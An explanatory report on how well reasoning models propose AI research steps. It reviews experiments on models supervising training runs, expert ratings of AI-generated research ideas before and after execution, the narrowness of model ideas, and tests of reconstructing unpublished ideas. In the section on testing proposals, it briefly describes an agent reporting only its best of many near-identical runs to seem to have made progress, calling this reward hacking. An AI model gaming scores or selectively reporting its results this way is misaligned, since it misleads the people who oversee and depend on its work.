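# Can reasoning models usefully propose the next steps in AI capabilities research?

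## What it means for a model to propose a research step

AI capabilities research aims to make AI models better. It involves thinking of changes to how developers build and train models, testing those changes, and keeping the ones that help. AI models now do a good deal of this work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of its newly merged code by May 2026. But before anyone writes code, someone has to think of a change worth testing and pick it over the alternatives. Once the result is in, someone has to decide what to do about it.

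In *LLMZero*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Amazon document a model making that kind of decision. They put a language model in charge of training a much smaller one, Qwen3-4B, on questions about music theory. The supervising model read the training logs and plots, then chose new settings and which saved copy of the small model to continue from. After a first phase, the small model scored 70.0% on validation questions that were never used in training. The supervisor then tightened five settings at once to make training more cautious, and the score fell to 67.2% and stayed there. The run had stalled without crashing, and the supervisor had to work out why and say what to try next.

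The score had been flat since step 25, even though the small model was still drifting from its starting point. Its updates had also become smaller, with the share that hit the cap on update size falling from 0.11 to 0.04. The gradients, which set the direction and strength of each adjustment, looked normal. The supervisor concluded from these readings that "training mechanics are healthy but the learning signal appears exhausted". It proposed larger adjustments, a looser cap and a weaker penalty for drifting. The validation score rose to 83.0%, and a further round of changes raised it to 87.0%.

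It is hard to say how much of that rise came from the diagnosis, because much of the proposal undid the supervisor's own earlier mistake, and the new phase ran for 100 steps while the previous two ran for 20 each. But the quality of the supervisor seems to matter. In a smaller version of the experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the search procedure fixed and changed the supervising model. With Claude Opus 4.8 supervising, the trained model reached 61.5% on a final test. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it reached 39.5%, which is below the 44.0% from ordinary training without a supervisor. When Opus could see only the reward, the trained model reached 49.5%.

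### Models, training and the stalled run

Most models that now do this work are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate text before answering. A model becomes an agent when it acts in repeated steps and uses tools, such as a code editor or a computing cluster.

Developers train such models in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. The resulting base model can continue a pattern but answers poorly when given a question without examples. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes how testers had to put several worked examples before each question. Post-training is everything after pretraining, and Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) describe it as the phase that turns base models into useful assistants.

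Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares the scores of several answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two are right and score 1, and six are wrong and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

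If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) addresses the case where the training questions are too easy for strong models. A related problem is entropy collapse, which *STARE* (2026) describes as common in GRPO-style training. Entropy measures how varied the model's output is. As it falls, the answers in a group become more alike, their scores stop differing, and learning stops. In a run that *What Broke & Why* (2026) analyses, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps while the run still appeared to be working. Each additional step reinforced the narrow behaviour, so continuing the run made the problem worse.

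When progress stalls, the readings alone don't determine what to try next. A model whose answers have all become the same may need a quite different fix from one for which the questions are too easy.

### Where proposals arise in the research loop

Fixing a stalled run is a small part of research. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives the most detailed breakdown available of the rest. It is named after a US database that breaks jobs down into tasks, and it lists more than sixty tasks that people do at leading AI companies, grouped into six phases. The table shows the phases, with short descriptions adapted from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), alongside the music example.

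| Phase | What it covers | In the music example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Whether this run deserves more computing time |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Which settings to change, and why |
| Build | Code and datasets | The training program and the music questions |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | The next 100 training steps |
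| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Reading the curves and explaining the stall |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | The written diagnosis |

The boundaries between the categories are loose. Epoch AI puts "monitoring runs", which includes fixing runs that go wrong, under Run, though this work also requires analysis and decisions. It also considered sorting the tasks by pretraining and post-training, but decided against it partly because tasks such as writing experiment code would appear in every stage. Each task has a rating from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement), and Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective.

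A proposal is a research idea stated fully enough to test. It includes what to change, why the change should help, and how to check whether it did. A model can make proposals at four points in this loop, and it may be good at one without being good at the others.

The broadest step is choosing a problem. Researchers interviewed in 2024 for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* distinguished high-level planning of research directions from detailed planning of experiments. Agents seem to do little high-level planning so far. When OpenAI sorted its own agents' output by the six phases, planning made up a minimal share.

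Inventing a method belongs to the Design phase. Here the model has a problem and an existing method, called the baseline, and must propose an idea that beats it.

A model can also propose the next step in an investigation already under way. The music example is of this kind, and *Interactive Training 2* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives another. In that work, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 steered the training of a very small model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, over a series of rounds that each began with a fresh copy of the model. The fifth round started at the hardest difficulty level and stalled at an accuracy of 0.154. GPT-5.5 then proposed a looser cap on updates and more exploration early on, and the next two rounds reached 0.208 and 0.232. Zhang and colleagues say that these are not controlled comparisons. In their logs, which include the failures, 22 of the 47 rounds that GPT-5.5 guided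 across five such projects set a new best.

The last kind of step is dropping a direction. The Amazon system did a modest version of this: every 15 minutes, a model compared the current run with the best finished one and chose whether to continue or stop. It stopped 62.1% of runs early. When Fang and colleagues turned this feature off for the music task, the final score barely changed, but the search was less than a third as efficient. Judging that one run will not overtake another is much easier than judging that a month's line of work is a dead end.

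All four involve what researchers call taste, the ability to tell which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before the work is done. Anthropic says people still have the advantage here, and names three parts of taste: choosing which problems matter, which results to trust, and when an approach has failed. Taste also saves compute, since an agent without it uses the full compute for every run, according to *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026).

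### Three things people mean by self-improvement

People often discuss this work as recursive self-improvement, but the phrase has become ambiguous. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, starts the history of such terms with I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some people now apply the phrase to any feedback from a model's abilities into better models, while others keep it for strong feedback. For judging proposals, asking what the model is improving is more useful than settling the definition.

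The model being improved is often a small test model. Rank and colleagues' PostTrainBench, for example, gives an agent a base model such as Qwen3-4B, a target such as a set of competition mathematics problems, and ten hours on a single AI chip. The agent itself gets no better, so "self-improvement" is a stretch. Small models are attractive because they train in hours, but changes that improve them may not transfer to larger models. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a commentator's overview, mentions about 700 automated experiments on the small nanochat model, of which about 20 produced changes that transferred. Fang and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples per task and left larger scales to future work. Anthropic reports that a method its agents found in an AI safety experiment did not transfer cleanly to its production-scale models.

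In other projects the model improves the software around itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a scaffold, meaning its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Changes to the scaffold are usually faster to make and easier to reverse than changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, rewrites its own scaffold while its weights stay frozen. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that the frozen model limits how much such rewriting can help. If that is right, an agent can get steadily better at using its model's existing abilities without raising that limit.

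In the remaining sense, which bears most directly on leading models, a model helps train its successor. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of generating training data, evaluating partly trained versions and steering training runs. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, companies often use new models for internal research before releasing them. These uses help, but they fall well short of what Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs and develops its successor entirely by itself. Anthropic says this has not happened yet.

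Most of the public, repeatable evidence about proposals comes from small test models, while the evidence about successor models comes mostly from the companies that build them.

### Four ways to test a proposal

The easiest way to test proposals is to have experts rate them, which works for any idea, including those too expensive to run. But raters see only how convincing an idea looks on paper, so they can miss whether it works. Raters also vary. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* criticises blind peer review as overstretched and partly random, and offers an alternative in which agents attempt the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the attempt. These graders know the problem intimately, but they may favour the approach they took themselves. The method has covered two papers so far.

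Another approach compares a model's choices with those of experts, or with outcomes that are already known. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had gone off course, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate model that could see how the session ended judged whether the researcher or the model had chosen better. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, however, so their actual results are unknown. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* tests whether a model can forecast the rest of a training run from the first 20%, along with the run's settings and code. This is a cleaner test because the forecasts can be checked against what happened, but a model that forecasts well may still have no research ideas of its own.

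Researchers can also check whether a model arrives at an idea that people later published, so the target is known to be worth finding. But the model may appear to invent an idea that it is recalling from its training data, and this risk grows with each release. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to match the gains from a recent training method they had never seen. By the time the write-up was ready, newer models had probably been trained on the paper describing that method. A test that looks for one particular idea can also mark down a different idea that is just as good.

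The most direct test of a proposal is to run it and measure the gain. Owen and Bye did this too, giving each of two models 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of computing on one AI chip). The measured gain can still be misleading. Training results vary by chance, so an agent that repeats nearly the same run many times and reports the best one will seem to have made progress. Raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking, but a score can also become a poor measure without any cheating. In one of the Amazon experiments, on science questions, the validation score kept rising while the score on a held-out test, which the supervisor could not see, fell.

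Running a proposal also tests the idea and its execution together, so a low score may mean that the idea was poor or that the model implemented a good idea badly. Owen and Bye found that even newer models that seemed to have memorized the published method did not fully match its results.

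## Generating ideas: how experts rate them before and after they are tried

One way to tell a poor idea from a poor implementation is to have skilled people carry out a model's ideas alongside ideas from human experts. Researchers at Stanford University did this in two linked studies. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), experts rated written proposals without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the team paid researchers to carry out some of those proposals and had other experts rate the results.

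### How the idea generator works

Si and colleagues built their generator around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. They kept the design simple and relied on volume. If only a small share of a model's ideas are good, it makes sense to produce thousands and search for the best. The generator handles one topic at a time, such as how to prompt a model to give more factual answers.

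1. The model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, by keyword or by following references. It stops at 120 papers and scores each one on whether it is on topic, reports computational experiments and could inspire new projects.
2. The model writes 4,000 short "seed" ideas. The prompt contains six worked examples, the titles and abstracts of ten papers picked at random from the top of the list, and the titles of all earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them.
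3. A small second model turns each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar ideas get similar lists. The generator drops any idea whose similarity to an earlier one is above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas survive.
4. The model expands the survivors into full proposals, each with a problem, a motivation, a method, an experiment plan and a fallback plan.
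5. The proposals compete in a tournament, and the generator outputs the winners.

The tournament is needed because models are bad at scoring proposals directly. Si and colleagues tested this on 1,200 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The models predicted review scores poorly when asked for them directly. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was shown one accepted and one rejected paper, both rewritten as proposals, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time.

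The generator therefore compares proposals in pairs, using the Swiss system from chess tournaments. Each round pairs proposals with similar numbers of wins, and the model gives a point to the one it judges better in each pair. After five rounds, every proposal has a score between 0 and 5. For 200 proposals this takes about 500 comparisons, whereas comparing every possible pair would take nearly 20,000.

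### How experts rated the ideas on paper

In the first study, 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, each wrote one proposal. They each had ten days and received $300, and the five best proposals each earned a $1,000 bonus. Seventy-nine reviewers, some of whom had also written proposals, produced 298 reviews. All the ideas concerned prompting, which means changing how people put a request to a model without changing its training. A model rewrote every proposal in the same style, and in a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling the human ideas from the AI ideas.

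On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. This difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but neither difference was statistically significant. When one of the authors picked the best AI proposals by hand, the overall score rose to 5.34. Only 17 of those 49 proposals were also among the winners of the automatic ranking tournament.

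This result was surprising in 2024, but the experts didn't submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea at about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves, the halves agreed 56.1% of the time on which ideas were among the best and which among the worst. Chance would give 50%, and ICLR reviewers, who see finished papers, reach 71.9% on the same measure. In Si and colleagues' study, reviewers' overall scores closely followed their scores for excitement (a correlation of 0.85) and novelty (0.73), but had almost no relation to their scores for feasibility (0.10).

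Another problem with the novelty ratings is that some of the ideas may not have been new. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents, most of them from a slightly cheaper version of the Stanford generator, and told the experts to look for copying. The experts judged that 24% of the documents copied an existing method outright or borrowed heavily from a few papers without credit, and the researchers whose work had been used confirmed it. Those documents included two of the four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples.

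The generator's last step checks proposals against existing papers, but Gupta and Pruthi report that this removes only about 1% of them. They didn't have anyone search for earlier papers that matched the human proposals, so it's unclear how much better the experts' ideas would have done. Still, a reviewer who spends half an hour on a proposal can easily miss that the model's idea came from an obscure earlier paper.

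### What happened when researchers ran the ideas

Sixty-six researchers joined the execution study, and 43 finished. Each chose topics they knew and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or an AI had come up with it. Nineteen of the finished projects used human ideas and 24 used AI ideas. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method itself. A panel of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of each idea, wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project.

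| Average rating (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, reviewers rating effectiveness had to guess whether a method would beat existing ones. After execution, reviewers could look at the results. The AI ideas led on every rating before execution but trailed on every rating afterwards. Neither group did well in absolute terms. On the reviewers' overall scale, 3 means a clear rejection from a major AI conference and 4 means "not good enough".

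The evidence is strong that the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores, but weak that the human ideas ended up better. On effectiveness, the AI ideas dropped by 1.88 points and the human ideas by 0.05. If both kinds of idea had fallen by the same amount, a difference that large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. The human ideas finished 0.66 points ahead, but with only 43 ideas, a gap of that size would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

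The final lead becomes statistically significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point. But all the reviews of one project concern the same idea, carried out by the same person, so even five bad reviews of one AI idea provide little evidence about AI ideas in general.

Si and colleagues attribute the clearer result to comparing each idea with itself, which should cancel out differences in quality between ideas. That can't be the main reason, because the ratings before execution barely predicted the ratings after it. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones, so subtracting one score from the other cancels very little. A simpler explanation is that the effect is bigger. The AI ideas' ratings fell 1.83 points more than the human ideas' did, which is the AI ideas' lead before execution (1.17) plus the human ideas' lead afterwards (0.66).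 The test shows that the AI ideas lost their lead.

Some of that early lead was probably luck. Across all ideas in the first study, reviewers' ratings of expected effectiveness averaged about 5.5 for AI ideas and 5.1 for human ideas. The gap was much larger among the ideas that researchers later executed. When ratings are this noisy, a group that scores unusually high the first time tends to score lower the second time, regardless of quality. Measured from the full-study averages, the AI ideas fell by about 1.4 points and the human ideas by about 0.3. The difference between these drops is smaller than the published one, but most of the AI ideas' fall remains.

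Careless execution doesn't seem to explain the fall. Reviewers judged that researchers followed the proposals about equally closely in both groups, and they gave the code the same average score. The larger change was in the information reviewers had. Before execution, they often rated a method on the assumption that it would work. Afterwards, they could see that one AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", hardly improved on a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed missing baselines, unusual metrics and high computing requirements, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

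Some AI proposals were also unrealistic. Six of them, and none of the human ones, included having people evaluate the model's output, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. One of the six had impressed its first reviewers with a plan to recruit native speakers of different languages, but a later reviewer marked the project down for lacking human evaluation. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist. But unrealistic plans were only a small part of the problem, since the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than those of the human ideas when Si and colleagues left out the six proposals with human evaluation.

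The main limit of both studies is that they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model and which newer models surpassed long ago. The ideas were also limited to prompting, and some addressed safety or social bias, so the results are weak evidence about proposals for training a stronger model. The finding about ratings is likely to hold up longer. Experts' scores for untested ideas, both human and AI, were a poor guide to how the ideas would turn out.

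### Ratings of ideas from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the execution study with reasoning models. The time required may be one reason, since the 43 researchers spent about 4,400 hours in total. In a later Stanford study, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), models carry out their own ideas instead. Other recent studies have returned to rating proposals without trying them.

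The largest of these studies, *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), compares models only with one another. It gave 14 models the titles and abstracts of the papers cited by a real paper and asked each for a new method. In more than 6,000 blind comparisons, 105 computer scientists voted on pairs of proposals. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came first, and Claude 4.5 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet came third and fourth.

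DeepSeek V3.2, an openly available Chinese model, came second when run inside a scaffold called AI-Researcher, which has the model refine its proposals over several rounds. It came seventh on its own. Based on their ratings, the scaffolded version has about a 73% chance of winning a comparison against the plain model. The other scaffolds the team tried with DeepSeek V3.2 all lowered its rating, so extra rounds of reflection don't reliably produce better ideas.

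*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to repeating the first Stanford study because it compares models with people. Six models searched a library of papers published up to the end of 2025 and wrote proposals in four areas of AI research, including machine learning systems and code generation. Eleven reviewers then rated 96 of the proposals mixed with 96 papers from 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 58 for presentation and the papers scored 63. For expected success, the proposals scored 50 and the papers scored 71.

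The proposals looked nearly as good as the human work, but reviewers thought they were less likely to succeed, which fits what happened in the execution study. The best of the six models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the human papers on soundness (51 against 50) and contribution (64 against 54), but lower on feasibility (67 against 75) and expected success (62 against 71).

The comparison favours the human ideas, though. People had already turned them into papers, which failed projects often never become, while nobody had tried the AI proposals. The reviewers could also often guess the source, labelling 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, and anyone who expects AI ideas to fail may mark them down. Most of the six models were small or cheap, and none was a flagship from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the study is weak evidence about what the strongest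 current models can propose.

### The narrow range of model ideas

Rating proposals one at a time can't show whether a model keeps proposing the same kind of thing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, since 95% of its seed ideas were near-copies of earlier ones. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) looked for subtler repetition in newer models.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan started from 11,683 published papers, about half from the main machine learning conferences and half from the general science journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a model identified a handful of earlier papers that seemed to have led to its central idea. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed one new idea. The researchers could then compare the models' ideas with the one the human authors had pursued.

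They classified every idea in two ways. The first label gives the reason for doing the project:

- a contradiction in existing results
- a missing explanation
- assumptions that are too narrow
- missing evidence or measurements
- separate lines of work that someone should connect, which they call a bridge
- a risk of failure
- a shortage of something such as data or computing power

The second label gives the kind of solution, which can be combining existing work (synthesis), extending a method to new conditions, making it more robust, deriving something mathematically, measuring something, building a system, or searching for a better design. For entropy collapse, where a model's answers become too alike, a bridge proposal might be to combine GRPO with a technique from another field, whereas a proposal about a missing explanation would be to study why the answers converge. GPT-5.4-mini assigned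 the labels, which closely matched those of two of the authors on a test set of 150 papers.

The table shows how often the ideas fell into the two categories that models favoured most, for the machine learning papers only.

| Source of the ideas | Reason is a bridge | Solution is synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 14.0% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 41.6% |
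| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.2% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.0% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.9% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.4% | 44.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.3% | 51.1% |

All nine models lean the same way. Chen, Zhao and Cohan measure the gap as the share of a model's ideas that would need a different label to match the human spread. They calculate it by adding up the differences between the human and model percentages across all seven labels and halving the total. For the reasons behind machine learning projects, the gap is 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 68% for GPT-OSS-120B. It is smaller for the *Nature Communications* papers, so the models' ideas seem to be narrowest in machine learning, the field that matters most for improving AI.

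Chen, Zhao and Cohan had each idea summarised in one sentence. "Integrate" was the main verb for 34% of the ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but for only 2% of the human ones. People were about ten times as likely as the models to propose to "replace" something, usually one specific part of an existing method.

Longer reasoning made the problem worse. With thinking mode on, the share of bridge ideas in machine learning rose from 73.8% to 85.9% for Qwen3-8B, and from 66.2% to 73.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These were the only two models tested both ways, and neither is among the strongest, so the result may not hold for leading reasoning models.

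The task may explain part of the gap. Giving a model six abstracts and asking for one idea naturally encourages it to combine them, and the original prompt described the model as skilled at "synthesizing ideas". Changing that word to "generating", along with other small edits, lowered the share of bridge ideas across all fields from 50% to 45% for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 52% to 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving these two models summaries of the full papers made both propose bridge ideas more often. Every version still gave the model a few papers to work from, while human researchers also draw on failed experiments and conversations with colleagues, so the results don't show what a model would propose after working on the problem for a month.

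Ideas from a narrow range can still be good individually. In the automatic ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly higher than the human ones for naming a precise bottleneck and avoiding generic language.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) supports a similar conclusion with a different method. Tang and Yang generated 219,655 ideas across 12 scientific fields using five models and five generation methods, most of which could search for more papers. They measured how far apart the ideas were in meaning, much as the Stanford generator does to find duplicates. Within a research area, the AI ideas were about 7.5% closer together than human papers were.

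The AI ideas were also closer to the papers they started from, with an average distance of 0.32, compared with 0.41 for later human papers that cited the same work. Of the five models, GPT-5.4 produced the closest ideas, at 0.29. The comparison with human papers is a little unfair, because a paper counted even if it cited just one of the five starting papers, perhaps only in passing, so some of the extra distance may come from papers on other subjects.

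Zhong and colleagues found that the models' proposals matched the problems researchers worked on in the 2026 papers far more often than the methods they used. One of their examples concerns mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Loading an expert that isn't already in fast memory takes time. The human authors retrained the router to prefer recently used experts. Qwen3.8-27B proposed leaving the model unchanged and adding software to predict which experts it would need and load them early.

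Another proposal from the same model did suggest retraining the router, so the model was able to come up with that approach. But when Zhong and colleagues generated up to 17 times as many proposals from two of the models, the overlap with human ideas rose only a little and levelled off far below the overlap among the human papers themselves. Overlap doesn't measure quality, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models but received the lowest ratings from reviewers.

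## Arriving at ideas that researchers had but the model had not seen

Zhong and colleagues let models propose ideas freely, then counted how often a proposal matched a human paper. A stricter test starts with a specific idea that researchers published after the model's training data ends, then checks whether the model can reach it. Unlike Owen and Bye's test, this one needs no experiments, so it can cover hundreds of papers.

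A model could propose countless ideas, and almost none of them would match the target idea. Researchers therefore give the model some help, and the amount varies a lot. *GIANTS* (2026) provides two earlier papers that the target paper built on and has the model produce the insight that came from combining them. That is a big hint, since picking those two papers out of the whole literature may be much of the difficulty.

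*Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could guess a paper's idea from the titles and abstracts of the earlier work it cites. Each model made five guesses per paper, and other models judged whether each guess matched. Of the 643 papers, 120 came from ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and the rest from journals in other sciences. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, matched with 13.3% of its guesses on average. The four best models then reviewed one another's guesses, and a tournament picked five of the twenty for each paper. Of the guesses picked, 36.0% matched. The combined system also had four times as many guesses to choose from, so the higher rate doesn't show that the reviewing helped.

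A paper's reference list hints at its idea, because the researchers compiled the list after they had the idea. If the list mixes papers on two subjects that rarely appear together, the idea probably combines them. Neither test measures how much its hints help the model.

### Ruling out memory

A model can pass any of these tests by remembering the paper. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) shows how much memory can matter in a related task, finding formulas that fit scientific data. In one set of problems, the true law contained structure that the published formula lacks. Models recovered the published formula 92% of the time where it was easiest to recall and 61% where it was hardest. They found the full law only 12% to 13% of the time, regardless of how easy the published formula was to recall.

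The answer can also leak through the materials researchers give the model. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by removing every reference dated on or after the day of publication, replacing the identities of the rest with numbers, and blocking web search. These steps don't help if the paper is in the model's training data.

To guard against models answering from memory, researchers usually pick papers that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data is supposed to end. Chen and colleagues repeated their test on the 236 papers published after the latest cutoff among their models. The combined system's match rate was 31.1%, so memory can't explain most of the original 36.0%. But cutoff dates are approximate, so many researchers also question the models directly.

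*IdeaScientist* (2026) gave each of five models the titles of ten recent papers and asked what the papers contained. It found no reliable recall, but ten is a small sample. A model that remembered a quarter of all the papers in the test would still remember none of a random ten about 6% of the time. The paper acknowledges that some of the models may still have known some of the targets.

*AgentIdeaBench* (2026) went further and had 21 models recite each target paper's background and references. The recited background had almost nothing in common with the real text. Models that reproduced more of the references and background scored slightly lower on the ideation test (a correlation of −0.32), which the researchers take as evidence that memory gives no advantage. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the oldest model got the most overlap with the real reference lists by making references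 up, and older models tend to have worse ideas anyway. Comparing models also can't show whether any one of them did better on the papers it remembered.

In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) ran the most thorough screen for papers a model already knew. They gave a model only a paper's title, up to the colon, and asked for the paper's problem, method and findings. A second model then scored the answer from 0 to 100 against a summary of the real paper. They first tried this with Claude Opus 5 on 849 papers from May 2023 to August 2026. The average score was 87.9 for papers from November 2025 and 52.6 for those from December, so the model's memory effectively ends around then. The main test excluded any paper on which at least one of five models scored 80 or more.

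For the 87 papers that remained, the average recall score ranged from 1.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 27.3 for its GPT-5.6 Sol. Guessing accounts for some of this, since a title often hints at the content. The screen also tested Claude Fable 5 instead of the newer Fable 5.1 used in the main test, and it could miss ideas that a model had absorbed from a talk or an earlier draft without connecting them to the title. Still, Astra recalled almost nothing and did nearly as well as the best model in the main test, so recall of the papers is unlikely to explain the main test scores.

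### Putting a price on hints

Wen and colleagues at Stanford University allow hints but penalize the model for using them. Their test resembles the game Twenty Questions and involves three models: the one under test, a guide given a summary of the target paper, and a judge.

1. The model under test thinks about what the idea might be, asks a multiple-choice question, and gives each possible answer a probability. The probabilities add up to 1.
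2. The guide picks one of the answers. It can't say anything else.
3. The model pays −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability it had given to that answer. An answer at one half costs one bit, an answer at one quarter costs two, and an answer that the model was sure of costs nothing.
4. The questions continue until the model submits an idea, which the judge compares with the target.

The total is the compression cost, *K*. It includes a penalty if the judge does not accept the idea in every reading. Acceptance in only one of three readings adds −log₂(1/3), or 1.58 bits.

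Wen and colleagues illustrate this with ResNet, a 2015 design for neural networks in which each block of layers learns a correction to its input. The numbers are invented. The model's first question is which field the idea belongs to, and it assigns probabilities of 0.45 to language processing, 0.25 to robotics and 0.30 to computer vision. The guide picks computer vision, which adds −log₂ 0.30, or 1.74 bits, to the total. After two more questions the model submits the right idea, and the total comes to 7.38 bits.

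Counting in bits is useful because the total gives a minimum for the model's chance of reaching the idea alone, if it asks itself the same questions and picks the answers at random using its own probabilities. By the theorem, if the guide's answers are expected to total *K* bits, the model's chance of reaching the idea without the guide is at least 2^(−*K*). For ResNet, that minimum is 2^(−7.38), or about 0.6%.

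The proof holds all the other randomness in the model's reasoning fixed. If the model, working alone, picks the same answers as the guide did, it will go through the same steps and submit the same idea. The chance of this is the product of the answers' probabilities. In the example, the first answer had a probability of 0.30 and the other two together had about 0.02, which gives about 0.006. An answer with probability *p* counts for −log₂ *p* bits, and *K* is the sum of these bits, so the product equals 2^(−*K*). This is a lower bound on the chance of submitting an idea that the judge accepts, because other series of answers might also lead to one.

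The cost varies from run to run, so the last step is to take an average:

chance without hints ≥ average of 2^(−*K*) ≥ 2^(−average *K*)

The second inequality holds because runs that need fewer bits count for more when we convert bits to probabilities. If half of the runs need 5 bits and half need 9, the average is 7 bits, which converts to a probability of 0.8%. Converting each run's bits to a probability first and then averaging gives 1.7%.

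All this depends on the model setting its probabilities before the guide answers, and on the guide having no other way to pass on information. The guide can be as capable as we like, because the bit count depends on what it communicates, not on how it worked that out. The guide can also send the model back to an earlier question to try again, but this adds to the count too. Keeping the first attempt from a given answer adds 0.07 bits, while keeping the second adds 5.32.

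### What the models needed on 87 papers

The targets were papers that, between May and September 2026, had topped the daily list of new research on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers. All are about deep learning, but they cover datasets and software as well as ways to improve models. Claude Opus 5 wrote the summaries, Fable 5 was the guide and GPT-5.5 was the judge.

The judge applied two standards. The looser one required the model to find the right research direction and describe a concrete, plausible idea. The stricter one also required it to find the paper's central object and what defines it, such as the mechanism that makes a method work.

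The model began each run by working down a ready-made map of 3,035 deep learning topics and then choosing one of 11 kinds of contribution, which gave it a starting point for its questions. It could then ask about one unclear aspect of its idea, suggest up to 64 phrases for a missing concept, or submit the idea. If none of the phrases was right, it could guess the first two letters of the right phrase and try again.

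In one practice run, on a paper about a system called SkillNet, the first 11.9 bits placed the idea in the area of memory and knowledge for language agents. By 32.8 bits the model had proposed a library of reusable skills, and by 48.2 bits a shared hub where a language model vets each contribution, which met the looser standard. The idea met the stricter standard at 64.1 bits, once it included an organised map of the skills and how they relate. It still left out some of what SkillNet does, such as creating skills from public code.

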